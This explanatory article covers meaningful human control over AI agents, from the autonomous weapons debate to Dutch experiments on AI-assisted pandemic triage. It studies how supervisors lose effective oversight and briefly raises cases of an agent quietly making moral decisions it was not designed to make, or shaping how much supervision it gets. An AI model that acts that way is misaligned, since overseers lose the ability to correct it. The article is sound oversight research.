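# Experiments on meaningful human control over AI agents in simulated emergencies

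## What meaningful human control is and what an experiment can test

Meaningful human control is control that lets a person understand, influence and answer for what an autonomous system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to cars, hospitals and rescue robots. A small group of researchers, mostly at Delft University of Technology and TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, study it by experiment. They put a participant, the supervisor, in charge of an AI agent in a simulated emergency, such as a hospital with too few beds or a burning building with people inside, and observe whether the supervisor actually controls what the agent does. The agent may be a robot or software, and it may act, advise or decide.

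Philosophers and engineers do not fully agree on what meaningful human control is, and what an experiment can show depends on the definition it uses.

### Origin in the debate on autonomous weapons

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, made an early demand for meaningful human control in its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013). The UK government had promised parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that an aircraft could legally fire based on its own sensor data, without a human authorising the attack, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 pointed out that some human always sets the parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little. It therefore asked for human control over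 each individual attack, with three requirements. The operator must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a target and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on its definition. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker could mean control over a whole weapon system and another control over a single strike. Governments have still not settled the matter. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. A few days later, a UN conference ended without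 a mandate for a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the weakened agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

The problem behind the phrase also arises outside weapons. When a machine acts with little human intervention and someone is harmed, there may be nobody who knew enough about the machine, or had enough influence over it, to be fairly held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that traffic accidents and medical decisions can affect a life as much as military operations can, and that people need the same kind of control there.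 In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) listed existing work on automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and social media moderation.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes how the Rotterdam fire department sends robots into buildings too dangerous for its crews. Firefighters mostly steer such robots by remote control, which is laborious, so the field wants robots that do more by themselves. But some choices in a fire are moral decisions, meaning that they affect people's welfare, rights or values and rules alone do not settle them. One example is whether to keep firefighters out of a building when that means leaving a victim inside.

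### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of the process through which a person acts, and derived two necessary conditions for control from these requirements.

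The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans, meaning that it would have behaved differently if those reasons, or the morally relevant facts, had been different. The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands it and their own responsibility for it. This person may be a designer or a user of the system.

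A fire commander whose first concern is to get people out sends a robot to search a burning house, and it finds a child in the back bedroom. Whether the robot was tracking the commander's reasons depends on whether it would have gone to the kitchen if the child had been there, and whether it would have given up the search if the commander had judged that the roof was about to fall and ordered that everyone's safety come first. If the victims in training happened to lie in the hottest rooms, a robot that learned to follow heat would do well in many fires without tracking the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a real example of this kind, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

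Tracing can fail in the same house even if the robot does everything right. The engineers know that its camera misses people under furniture, but they assume the commander will decide when to rely on it. The commander accepts that responsibility but believes the camera sees everyone. Neither has both the knowledge and the acceptance of responsibility that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and they count it as a responsibility gap even though no one intended any misuse.

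A system can meet both conditions, tracking and tracing, without being good. An officer who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both, and is then clearly to blame. The reasons the system responds to may also be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator, which raises the question of how to tell from its behaviour whose control it is under.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues that tracking cannot answer that question. It distinguishes the reasons that move a person, which are mental states, from good reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motive but no good reason. Theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's concern good reasons, since even an addict acts on motives, so a system under meaningful human control must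 track good reasons too. But on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone in the same circumstances. If a child is in the back bedroom, the commander, the engineer and any bystander all have a reason to search it. A robot that responds to this fact therefore does not single out any of them.

Veluwenkamp considered three responses to this problem. The first is to deny that moral reasons are shared in this way, which means rejecting many moral theories. The second is to let the system track people's motives, but the idea would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility that made it appealing. The third, which Veluwenkamp found most plausible, is to keep tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves and use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

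In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply to this view. They accept that the system must track good reasons, but hold that these reasons reach it through the roles people occupy. For example, the head of a research group who delegates correspondence to an AI agent has a duty to keep manuscripts confidential as a member of the institution and to make time for students as their supervisor. An agent that tracks these reasons tracks one identifiable person's reasons, even if everyone shares the underlying values. Baum and colleagues concede that this limits the framework to cases where someone holds such a role.

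The reply suits emergency services, where a commander or a triage doctor has defined duties. It is less clear that tracking can still serve as a test of responsibility, because the reply identifies the responsible person by role, and facts about roles are close to what tracing already covers. If Veluwenkamp is right, researchers who show that an agent acted on a supervisor's values have not yet shown that the supervisor is responsible for what the agent did. They must also find out what the supervisor understood.

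### Four properties that engineers can build

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into a specification, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft worked out four properties that a system of humans and agents should have.

The first is a specified moral domain of operation. Car makers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought to operate, and ask designers to build in limits that keep the agent inside them. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. They admit that the moral boundary will stay blurred because people disagree about values and cannot quantify most of them. Humans must therefore remain able to judge when to depart from it.

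The second property is that humans and agents have compatible mental models of the task, each other's abilities and who is doing what. A mismatch can be dangerous, for example when a driver believes the car's automation is steering but the automation is set to leave steering to the driver.

Ability and authority to control make up the third. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule of proportion from earlier work on human-machine systems:

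ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and be responsible only for what they have authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver whose car alerts them at the last second still has authority over the car but is not able to control it in time.

Fourth, explicit links must connect the agent's actions to humans who are aware of their responsibility. Whoever makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out. It should also be possible to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it, which in practice means keeping records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

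### In, on and off the loop

People often describe a person's position relative to the "loop" in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate three positions with a firefighting robot. With a human in the loop, the robot does nothing without informed human approval, as when a firefighter steers it remotely. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary, for instance to overrule its route. With the human off the loop, the robot explores the building and makes decisions, including moral ones, without an operator.

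These labels leave out important details, such as who hands over a decision, when, and with what explanation. Researchers at TNO and Delft record such details in team design patterns. Each pattern is a reusable description of who does, decides and monitors what in a team of humans and agents, together with its requirements, advantages and drawbacks. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) draws the patterns as round humans and rectangular agents lifting blocks. Red blocks stand for moral tasks and blue blocks for other tasks. An agent drawn with half a heart can recognise a moral decision but not resolve it. The paper's triage experiment compares three patterns, ranging from an agent that only advises to one that makes every decision after prior instruction.

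Being in the loop, with a formal right to overrule, does not guarantee control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat an example from the weapons debate, in which an operator's whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator is in the loop for every action but has no meaningful control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that a manager who signs off an algorithm's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates is in much the same position. They add that people lose the ability to take control if they go a long time without using it. A driver who never drives, for example, loses both the skill to take over and situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Van der Waa and colleagues draw on a NATO research group for the standard that people must be able to make informed choices in sufficient time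 to influence the system, and a right to overrule does not by itself give them the information or the time to do so.

### Why researchers build simulations

Whether a supervisor has the information and the time is an empirical question, and Verhagen and colleagues argue that researchers should answer it before anyone adopts such a system. Written scenarios are poorly suited to this because readers are given the relevant facts, told which decision is the moral one and usually allowed unlimited time. A supervisor in a real emergency has to notice that a decision is a moral one while attending to other things, and may miss it. Field trials would reproduce that pressure, but researchers cannot let an agent misjudge real victims to see whether its supervisor catches the error, and no two fires are alike enough for a fair comparison.

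An interactive simulation falls between the two. In van der Waa and colleagues' triage task, patients keep arriving, time is short and there are too few resources to follow every medical guideline, so participants cannot avoid moral choices. The researchers can give each participant the same patients and record every intervention. But participants know that no one is in danger, which may change how carefully they watch and how responsible they feel.

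In these experiments, the independent variable is what the researchers deliberately change, such as the team design pattern or the time available. The dependent variable is what they measure, such as how often supervisors intervene or how much control they report having. In a within-subjects design, every participant works under all the conditions. This requires fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. However, practice or fatigue from one round can affect the next, so researchers usually vary the order of the conditions to offset this. In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition. This avoids carryover, but the groups may differ by chance, so researchers need more participants to tell a real effect from those differences.

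Choosing the dependent variable is harder, because how much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have. Research on driving has the same problem, so *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' questionnaire answers with measures of their behaviour.

These experiments are all limited to testing control during operation, but designers and organisations also exercise control beforehand. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) distinguishes real-time control, which depends on situation awareness, from prior control, which depends on the ability to imagine what the machine will encounter when nobody can reach it. In the paper's example, someone plans a drone's route over a village to avoid the sacred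 buildings. The planner is in control if the village is as they pictured it, even though the drone flies alone, but control may be lost if the drone encounters a funeral procession that no one foresaw.

Some scholars of weapons law insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think that sound targeting procedures set in advance can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept control at a distance, but doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough for procedures alone to ensure it. For AI agents that carry out long chains of small actions, Baum and colleagues argue that real-time oversight has a structural limit, because approving each step defeats the purpose of delegating, and a harmful pattern may become visible only after many steps that each looked reasonable. In their example, an agent has a good reason for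 declining each meeting, but by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students.

A laboratory session captures little of this. One of the triage patterns lets participants instruct the agent before it starts, but the researchers have already chosen the agent, the task and the form of the instructions. In a fire service, manufacturers, trainers and commanders would make those choices. A supervisor who fails in the simulation might have done well with a month's training or a better procedure.

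## Pandemic triage with health professionals: three ways to divide decisions

In November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, van der Waa and colleagues asked seven health professionals in the Netherlands to triage fictional patients in a simulated hospital. The participants worked first alone and then with an AI agent, dividing the work in three ways, called team design patterns. The experiment was small and exploratory, and most of its data come from interviews, but a later triage study at TNO reused its simulated hospital and all three patterns.

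### A hospital with too few beds

The participant plays the doctor on duty in an emergency unit. Patients with the virus appear in a waiting room on the screen, and the doctor sends each one to intensive care, the general ward or home. Patients sent home receive no care. The doctor can look up each patient's age, profession, marital status, severity of symptoms and general fitness. A round has 16 patients. Van der Waa and colleagues built the task in MATRX, an open-source framework from TNO for simulating work that humans and agents do together. They tested the order of the patients in several pilots to make sure dilemmas would arise.

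A linear formula changes each patient's health over time, depending on their symptoms, fitness and care. The illness progresses much faster than a real one, so patients can recover or die within the round, and a bar at the top of the screen shows the number of recoveries and deaths. Patients in the waiting room get no care and deteriorate.

Participants also received medical and ethical guidelines based on real Dutch triage guidelines. The scenario is "code black", the Dutch term for a crisis in which hospitals can no longer give everyone normal care. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), who later ran the task with lay participants, describe a hospital with three intensive care beds and six ward beds. One of their guidelines makes a health worker who caught the virus on duty more eligible for care than an otherwise similar patient. They also explain that rules favouring younger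 patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones do not settle the choice between a fit old patient and an unfit young one.

Scarcity and time pressure make moral decisions unavoidable. Suppose one intensive care bed is free and two severely ill patients are waiting. The guidelines may call for intensive care for both, so the doctor has to depart from them for one patient and needs a reason for choosing which. Everyone in the waiting room gets sicker while the doctor thinks. Even giving a ward bed to a patient who plainly needs one can be a moral decision, because the doctor does not know whether someone sicker will soon arrive and need it.

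The professionals found the simulation fairly believable. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave it an average of 75.7 for how well it matched their own idea of triage and 76.4 for how well the stressors matched what they would expect in reality. They gave these ratings after the first round, which they did without an agent, so the ratings cover the hospital and the time pressure but not the collaboration with agents. Two of the professionals thought patients arrived too fast.

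### Who decides and who may overrule

*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) had already outlined four patterns for dividing moral decisions between humans and agents, using surgical robots and surveillance drones as examples. They ranged from the human making every moral decision to the agent making them all. The paper warned that an agent's explanations could bias the person who reads them, and that a supervisor who answers for every moral decision, including the ones they missed, could become an "ethical scapegoat". The triage experiment compares three patterns.

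| Pattern | Who decides | What the supervisor can overrule | Claimed advantages | Claimed risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The supervisor, with advice from the agent | All of the agent's advice | A sense of complete control; useful extra information | The advice may bias the supervisor unnoticed; the workload stays the same |
| Dynamic task allocation | The agent takes ordinary decisions and passes moral ones to the supervisor | The allocation of any patient | Less work, so more time for moral decisions; a sense of working together | Checking the allocation takes time; the supervisor no longer makes every decision |
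| Supervised autonomy | The agent, following values that the supervisor stated beforehand | Nothing during the round | Very fast decisions; the supervisor can improve the agent between rounds | Discomfort in the supervisory role; too many decisions to follow |

To build the decision support agent, the researchers asked ten people without medical expertise to choose care for each of the 16 patients, with no limit on beds. The agent recommended the most frequent choice, or the next most frequent if no bed was free for that choice. It also showed statistics, such as the patient's chance of survival under each level of care. It needed no model of moral values because it never made a decision.

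In dynamic task allocation, the agent only has to recognise moral decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that this takes a less sophisticated model of values than making them would. But if the agent is bad at both recognising them and explaining itself, it will make moral decisions it was never designed to make, and the supervisor will not notice. The researchers also foresaw that supervisors might feel in control because they could change the allocation, yet lack the time to change it well.

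Van der Waa and colleagues intend supervised autonomy for tasks such as missile defence, where humans are too slow, or underground rescue, where communication is unreliable. In the triage task, the agent waited a fixed time for each patient and then acted. The supervisor could watch and ask for explanations but could not stop it. Supervisors exercise control by stating their values, watching the result and then correcting the instructions, but participants did only the first two. They filled in one questionnaire about their values before the dynamic task allocation round. The agent used the same answers in the supervised autonomy round, which came last, so nobody could correct the instructions and see the effect.

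### How the agent turned values into a score

In both patterns that used the questionnaire, the agent scored patients by a fixed rule. A patient received 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The agent then adjusted this base score for four characteristics: age (60 and over, or younger), profession (medical or not), gender, and whether the patient had children. For each characteristic, the supervisor had either chosen a group to prioritise or answered "no priority". Patients in the preferred group gained 0.25, and the others lost 0.25. "No priority" left the score unchanged.

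score = base score for symptoms + adjustments for age, profession, gender and children

A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

For example, a supervisor might prioritise patients under 60, medical workers and parents, with no preference about gender, when a nurse and a retired teacher are waiting.

| | Nurse, 45, woman, two children | Retired teacher, 72, man, two children |
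|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | average: 2 | severe: 3 |
| Age | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Profession | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gender | 0 | 0 |
| Children | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Score | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Care by symptoms alone | ward | intensive care |
| Care with the supervisor's values | intensive care | intensive care |

Applying the supervisor's values moves the nurse from the ward to intensive care and keeps the teacher in intensive care. The two now have equal scores, although only he is severely ill. If only one intensive care bed is free, the agent in dynamic task allocation passes both patients to the supervisor. The agent in supervised autonomy gives the bed to whichever patient comes first, which may be the nurse. A supervisor who expressed three general preferences on a questionnaire may not have intended for her to get the bed ahead of him.

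The rule has other consequences that a supervisor could hardly guess from the questions. A single preference never changes a patient's level of care. Two in a patient's favour raise it, because 2 + 0.5 reaches the cut-off of 2.5, but lowering it takes three against, because 3 − 0.5 still counts as intensive care. No combination moves a patient by more than one level. The questionnaire also records only the direction of a preference, so a supervisor who would use age only to choose between equally ill patients cannot say so. The score does not include general fitness, although the supervisor can see it and it affects how patients fare in the simulation.

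The rule also determines which decisions reach the supervisor in dynamic task allocation. Suppose two severely ill patients compete for the last intensive care bed and differ only in that one has children. If the supervisor has stated no preferences, the scores are equal and the agent passes the decision on. If the supervisor has prioritised parents, the scores are 3.25 and 2.75, and under the rule as van der Waa and colleagues describe it, the agent does not pass the decision on because there is no tie. Supervisors who state a preference can therefore lose the decisions that depend on it. The description published with the code, MATRX's *Meaningful Human Control over agents in a code black pandemic triage task*, is broader. It counts any shortage of beds for several patients as a dilemma and also mentions "otherwise difficult" decisions. Later firefighting experiments, described in *Agent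 Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, allocate decisions by how morally sensitive the situation is.

Such an agent only partly meets the tracking condition, because it responds to a few of the supervisor's stated preferences and misses most of the reasons behind them. It would consider whether a patient has children, but not whether the patient is the only person who could look after them. More recent projects aim for richer models. *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High*, from the US software company Kitware, describes an $11.5 million contract to develop triage decision-makers, built on large language models, that weigh several priorities and adapt to how the responsible person reasons.

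### Three kinds of explanation

Van der Waa and colleagues had the agents give three types of explanations, because supervisors can correct an agent only if they understand how it reaches its decisions.

A confidence explanation shows how sure the agent is, for example by giving the number of similar past cases in which its advice was right. This helps the supervisor decide how much to rely on the agent.

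Feature attributions list the facts that counted towards a decision. In the decision support round, these were the five patient characteristics that the lay raters had mentioned most often for the care in question. The list is quick to read and can expose a bias, for instance if marital status influenced the advice against the guidelines. But it does not explain why a fact mattered, and earlier research found that such lists can be unreliable or misleading.

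A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one option over another. It can be hard to know which alternative the person has in mind. This is easy in decision support, because the agent can explain why it recommended one option when a doctor is about to choose another. In dynamic task allocation, the agent can explain why it passed a patient to the supervisor by contrasting a moral decision with an ordinary one. For supervised autonomy, van der Waa and colleagues recommended only feature attributions, because the supervisor has so little time.

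### Seven professionals thinking aloud

Four of the participants had experience as triage volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. The researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks. Each session lasted about two hours, with one participant and one interviewer. Participants did a round alone, then one each with decision support, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy. One person missed the dynamic task allocation round because of a technical fault.

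During the rounds with an agent, participants said aloud what they were doing and why. The researchers told them to follow the guidelines, and to use their own moral values where the guidelines seemed inconclusive or inappropriate. After each of these rounds, participants answered questionnaires, which the interviewer used as a starting point for open questions.

No validated questionnaire for control over an agent existed, so van der Waa and colleagues wrote eight statements, which participants rated from 1 to 5. They covered:

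- difficulty in keeping an overview of patients and resources
- time pressure
- feeling responsible for the patients' well-being
- deciding under inconclusive guidelines
- making decisions that one would not want to make in real life
- discomfort about some decisions
- making decisions for patients that mostly led to a good division of care
- making decisions that mostly led to a good division of care for all patients

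These statements reflect the strain of triage better than they reflect control. None of them covers whether the participant could have stopped the agent or knew what it would do next. Several concern "decisions I made", which makes little sense in supervised autonomy, where the participant made none. Van der Waa and colleagues did not present the ratings as a standalone measure. They had also proposed comparing a team's behaviour with ethical guidelines and with the supervisor's moral values, but this experiment covered only the experience of control.

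### Advice that changed minds

With decision support, all seven participants felt strongly responsible for the patients. Four chose the highest rating and three the next highest. They reported adequate control, and all considered their decisions consistent with the guidelines and their own values. The survival statistics helped them cope with the time pressure.

Participants took the advice as confirmation when it matched their own opinion, and many took a mismatch as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice represented what doctors in general would do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. Another disregarded the explanations for the same reason.

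The assumption was natural, since the pattern is meant for agents that learn from doctors. But this agent's advice came from ten lay people who had not had to ration beds. The participants deferred to it as if it reflected medical experience, and they still felt in control. Van der Waa and colleagues had listed this risk, that advice would bias people without their knowing it.

People can change their minds after advice without losing control, because the advice may be better than their first answer. Control depends on whether they can tell good advice from bad. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, only 12% of physicians at first correctly answered a triage question by choosing to give full-dose aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. Many of the gains in accuracy after AI assistance came on this question.

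Several studies suggest that people often fail to correct bad advice from an AI agent. Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, gave participants in a simulated pandemic either sound or biased advice. Their exploratory data suggested that people may not have enough control to correct an agent's bias. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a Radboud University thesis on the same comparison, reached a similar conclusion for agents that gave no explanations. In *Do as AI say*, even physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a colleague. Those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with it.

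The form of the advice may matter too. *Just Following AI Orders* tested how a biased algorithm affected decisions about whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Clinicians and lay people both followed its biased recommendations, but they kept their original, unbiased judgement when the algorithm flagged a description of the situation without recommending an action. The triage agent gave both a recommendation and statistics, and participants found the statistics most valuable. Statistics alone might have supported them without steering them towards the majority view of ten lay raters, but the triage experiment did not test this.

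### Sharing patients and losing the overview

Participants liked the speed of dynamic task allocation. It helped them focus on their own patients, and one deliberately left patients with the agent so that those patients would get care sooner. Everyone valued being able to overrule the allocation and said this added to their sense of control.

Five of them nevertheless found it hard to keep an overview. A patient whom the agent sent to intensive care might take a bed that a participant had been counting on, so they felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. Three stressed that this often left them under too much pressure to exercise adequate control. Reserving some beds for each participant's own patients might have reduced this problem, although it could also have left beds empty while patients waited.

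Others dealt with the pressure by trusting the agent. Two said they relied on its decisions because they had seen it follow the values they had stated, which gave them more time for their own patients. Two participants also kept the agent's allocation without reading its explanations because reading took too long. This may be reasonable with a reliable agent, but the supervisor's right to take a patient back protects that patient only if the supervisor notices a problem. Van der Waa and colleagues do not report how often participants changed the allocation, so readers cannot compare how much participants valued this right with how often they used it.

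Participants' average rating for feeling responsible for patients fell from 4.58 with decision support to 4.16. The group was so small that one person answering one point lower would shift the average by about 0.15, so two or three such answers would account for the drop. The interviews are somewhat stronger evidence, since participants tended to feel responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's. A supervisor who does not feel responsible for half the patients in the hospital cannot be the person the tracing condition requires, even if the organisation has given them that role.

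### Watching without being able to intervene

All participants found supervised autonomy uncomfortable, mainly because they could not overrule the agent. One said, "I do not feel part of a team." Four lacked the motivation to supervise, which they attributed to stress and to losing their overview at the pace of the round. They felt least responsible for the patients under this pattern.

Some participants recognised that the agent used the values they had given it. Two said it complied with their answers, and three said they understood its reasoning. One of these participants added that understanding the agent did not mean always agreeing with its triage decisions. This is unsurprising, because the scoring rule was coarse and general preferences about age or parenthood do not commit anyone to a particular choice between two patients.

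None of the participants felt they had exercised control by filling in the questionnaire. Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people feel more control when they can immediately see the effects of their control. They suggested that an agent could explain the consequences of an instruction in advance, for example by simulating its own behaviour. A supervisor could then have seen that prioritising medical workers, parents and people under 60 gives a moderately ill nurse the same priority as a severely ill man of 72, and changed their answers.

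The finding is stronger evidence against this version of supervised autonomy than against control by prior instruction in general. The participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a system they had just encountered and could not revise their answers. Doctors might feel more strongly that they had shaped an agent's behavior if their hospital had spent weeks testing it and adjusting its rules.

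The researchers told participants to stay critical because they were responsible for the agent's behaviour, but in this round participants could not change it. This breaks Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should be proportionate to authority, and it put participants close to the position of the ethical scapegoat. Those who did not feel responsible may have judged their situation correctly.

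### Explanations left unread

Participants said explanations were useful, but they seldom read them during the task. "All that text took too much time to read," one said about decision support, and several suggested showing the information visually. About supervised autonomy, a participant said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Those who asked for an explanation most often did so because the agent's choice differed from their own. All of them felt they learned more in that round from watching the agent than from its explanations.

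Van der Waa and colleagues noticed that explanations are supposed to keep people from trusting an agent too much, but people who already trust it do not read them. They proposed that agents should monitor the supervisor's workload and adapt the timing and form of explanations, and how the two work together. This could help, but an agent that judges when its supervisor is too busy would also influence how much supervision it receives.

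More time might not solve the problem by itself. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their records. The physicians then saw a computed estimate, with or without an explanation, and gave a final rating. They took a median of three hours in total, or about three minutes per patient. Laxar and colleagues measured how far the advice moved them:

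weight on advice = (first rating − final rating) / (first rating − advice)

Weight on advice measures how far a physician moved from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. A physician who starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 50% has a weight of 10/30, or 0.33, which was also the median. In 30% of cases the physicians did not change their estimate, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice. Explanations made no significant difference, with a median weight of 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without. Months later, however, the physicians remembered having more trust in the system that explained its advice, rating it 7 out of 10 against 4 for the other.

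This resembles the Dutch professionals' view that explanations were valuable in retrospect, although they had hardly used them. The chart Laxar and colleagues used mixed real and fictional factors with randomly generated values, so it could not have helped anyone detect a bad estimate. Their result shows that people can come to trust a system more because of an explanation that contains no real information about its reasoning, but it does not show that good explanations are useless.

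### What seven participants and a fixed order allow one to conclude

All participants did the rounds in the same order, from no agent to full autonomy. By the supervised autonomy round, they had been working and answering questions for most of two hours, and fatigue may explain some of their reluctance to supervise. They had also just lost the ability to take patients back from an agent, which may be more unpleasant than never having had it. Practice, however, would have made the last round easier. The interviews cannot separate these influences from the effect of the pattern.

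The rounds differed in more than who had authority. Decision support came with survival statistics, and five participants missed having them in the next round. Its advice reflected the majority view of laypeople, while the other agents followed each participant's stated values. A preference for decision support could therefore be a preference for making every decision, for having the statistics, or for both. Some participants wanted an agent that had these statistics and would also take over some of the patients.

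Percentages mean little with seven people, and the researchers found these seven through their own networks, not by random sampling. Even in a random sample of seven health professionals, a view shared by three could be held by anywhere from about 10% to 82% of the profession, at the 95% confidence level. A view shared by all seven could be held by as few as 59%.

The published counts do not always agree either. In one passage three participants prefer decision support, in another five rank it first, and in a third all seven prefer it. For dynamic task allocation, the paper contrasts five participants under high workload with "the other two", but only six people completed that round. The introduction describes the participants as ambulance nurses, but the methods section describes them as triage volunteers and hospital staff. These discrepancies make it unwise to rely on any exact ranking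 of the patterns.

The reasons that participants gave are more robust than their rankings. An agent that fills shared beds affects its supervisor's options in any round, and being rested does not help a supervisor who has no way to overrule the agent. One professional deferred to "other doctors" when there were none, which is enough to show that someone can feel in control without checking the advice. Measuring how often this happens, and how much harm it does, requires a record of what people did as well as what they said. In their later study, Van den Bosch and colleagues varied the order of the three patterns and compared the teams' decisions with the guidelines.

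## The same triage task with lay participants: control as feeling, rule-following and personal values

The interviews with seven professionals showed how people experience working with an agent, but not how good the teams' decisions were. Three months later, in February 2021, researchers at TNO repeated the triage task with 21 people without medical training and scored the decisions. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. Their main goal was to find a practical way to measure control, and their secondary goal was to compare the three team design patterns.

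During the second wave of COVID-19, the Dutch were publicly debating a government protocol for rationing intensive care on non-medical grounds. Van den Bosch and colleagues assumed this debate would help participants take the moral side of the task seriously. Several participants told the experimenter that some decisions weighed on them, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing.

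### What changed from the first study

The participants were between 19 and 47 years old, had higher education and were comfortable with technology. The researchers excluded anyone who studied or worked in medicine. Each participant first triaged 16 patients alone, which served as the baseline, and then 16 more under each of the three patterns: decision support, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy. Unlike van der Waa and colleagues, the researchers put the patterns in random order, which spreads the effects of fatigue and practice over all three.

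Randomising the order of the other rounds does not control for the baseline always coming first. Participants had practised using the interface but had never triaged a patient, so poor decisions in the baseline may reflect inexperience as much as the absence of an agent.

Each pattern also had its own series of 16 patients, the same for every participant, so a difference between two patterns could come from the patients. Van den Bosch and colleagues made the four series similar, but with three intensive care beds, one or two extra severely ill patients can change how well any team is able to do.

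Dynamic task allocation changed too. In the first study, the agent proposed which patients it and the supervisor would each take, and the supervisor could overrule the proposal. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe the new version in two ways. In their abstract and results, the human assigns some patients to the agent. In their appendix, the agent scores every patient and passes to the supervisor those whose scores lie within 0.5 of each other. It also alerts the supervisor when a shortage of beds forces it to give a patient less care than it otherwise would, and the supervisor can then take over that patient.

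The two accounts are compatible if the supervisor delegates patients and the agent returns the difficult ones. But they differ on who has to recognise a moral decision. A supervisor who hands out the patients has to notice which ones raise a dilemma, whereas if the agent sorts them, it can keep a dilemma that the supervisor never sees. The results cannot show which arrangement helped.

### Feelings, rules and values

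Van den Bosch and colleagues divide control into three components. They start from perceptual control theory, a psychological theory in which people act to make what they perceive match what they intend. Someone who leads a team that includes an agent has several intentions at once, and each component corresponds to one of them.

Subjective control is the leader's experience of being able to steer the team. After each round, participants used a five-point scale to rate four statements about whether they found it hard to keep an overview, felt time pressure, thought most decisions had been appropriate at the time, and thought care had ended up well distributed. The researchers also showed them four randomly chosen decisions again and asked how content they were with each.

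Normative control is the ability to make the team comply with rules from an outside authority, here the triage guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience went through all 64 patient cards in three hours and marked, for each patient, which of the three levels of care complied with the guidelines. A team's score was the share of its decisions that the nurse had marked as compliant.

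Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the leader's own values where the guidelines give no clear answer. After the baseline round, participants said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should each play a role when intensive care beds are scarce. For each yes, they chose which group should be more eligible. The researchers then scored each triage decision +1 if it was consistent with these answers, −1 if inconsistent and 0 if unrelated, and averaged the 16 scores.

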